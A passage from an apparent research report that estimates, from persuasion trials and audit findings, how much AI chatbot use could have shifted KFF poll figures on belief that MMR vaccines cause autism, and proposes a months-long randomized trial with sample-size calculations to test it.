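In most of the trials, researchers assigned people to discuss a vaccine with a chatbot meant to change their minds, and paid them to stay for several minutes. Someone at home might read two sentences and close the app, so the trials probably overstate the effect of a single ordinary answer. But people who look something up because they are worried may pay closer attention than paid participants, and they can return to the subject many times.

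The conspiracy study can be used to estimate roughly how much chatbots could have changed KFF's figures. In its first experiment, 27% of believers fell below the midpoint of the scale after arguing with the chatbot, compared with 2% of the control group, so one conversation made about a quarter of believers stop endorsing their theory.

Suppose ordinary chatbots refuted the MMR claim just as effectively, and 41% of weekly AI health users had asked about vaccines in the past year, as the earlier estimate from conversation records suggests. If 20% of weekly users would otherwise endorse the claim, chatbots would lower that figure by

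0.41 × 0.25 × 20 ≈ 2 points.

Now suppose that every answer argued *for* the claim and converted a quarter of the 80% who would otherwise reject it. Endorsement would rise by

0.41 × 0.25 × 80 ≈ 8 points.

So even if chatbots had always argued that MMR vaccines cause autism, and done so as persuasively as GPT-4 Turbo argued against conspiracy theories, they would have produced only about half of KFF's gap. A quarter is also probably too high for people who are sure the claim is false. The effect could be larger if users had repeated conversations or if a higher share of them asked about vaccines.

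Audits find that chatbots usually refute the claim, so chatbot use is more likely to have slightly narrowed KFF's gap than to have widened it. If it did narrow the gap, differences between people who use chatbots and those who don't would have to explain slightly more than 15 points.

Most of the trials described here stopped measuring effects well before six months, and in the Pennsylvania trial the chatbots' effects had disappeared within 45 days. Someone who asks a chatbot about vaccines once a year will, on average, have last asked about six months before a pollster calls. If effects on belief fade as quickly as those in the Pennsylvania trial, most of any effect chatbots had on KFF's respondents would have worn off before the interview, whether it made false beliefs stronger or weaker.

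The trial in China is the closest to everyday use because parents could ask any question at any time. They asked a median of 12 questions, and about a quarter of all questions concerned safety and side effects. But the chatbot covered only one vaccine and drew its answers from checked sources. A parent who uses a general chatbot may start with a question about sleep and get to vaccines through a search result from the CDC's rewritten page on autism.

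### A trial that would match the poll

To test KFF's result directly, researchers would need to study ordinary chatbots over several months. They could encourage some people to start using one, since it would be hard to forbid anyone to. They would recruit adults who rarely or never ask AI about health, then offer a random half of them a free chatbot subscription and regular suggestions to use it for health questions. The other half would get the same offer after the trial. The suggestions should cover health in general, because prompting people to ask about vaccines would make them do so far more often than they normally would.

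Participants would answer KFF's four questions at the start and again after three, six and twelve months. The questionnaire would also include some true statements about vaccines and a "don't know" option. Researchers would compare everyone who received the offer, including people who ignored it, with everyone who did not. Comparing only those who accepted would repeat the poll's self-selection problem, because people who accept such an offer differ from people who don't.

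This comparison needs a large sample because many people would ignore the offer. Suppose the offer raised weekly use of AI for health from 10% to 40%. If weekly use increased belief in the MMR claim by the full 15 points, the two groups would differ by only 4.5 points (0.30 × 15). The trial would need about 1,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If weekly use increased belief by 5 points instead, it would need nearly 12,000 in each group. Adjusting for each person's initial belief would reduce these numbers.

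With participants' permission, researchers could also read their chatbot conversations. If belief in false claims rose only among people who had asked about vaccines, the chatbot's answers would be the likely cause, and the researchers could see which ones. They could encourage a third group to use an ordinary search engine, to test whether chatbots have a different effect from looking things up more often.

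A long trial with a chatbot is practical. For *Effects of a Theory- and Evidence-Based, Motivational Interviewing–Oriented Artificial Intelligence Digital Assistant*, researchers in Hong Kong gave 91 vaccine-hesitant adults access to a specially designed chatbot for five weeks and measured their attitudes again after three and six months. They had only 177 participants, including the control group, so a trial to match the poll would have to be many times larger. It would also have to record which model each person used, because companies would probably replace their chatbots at least once during the trial.
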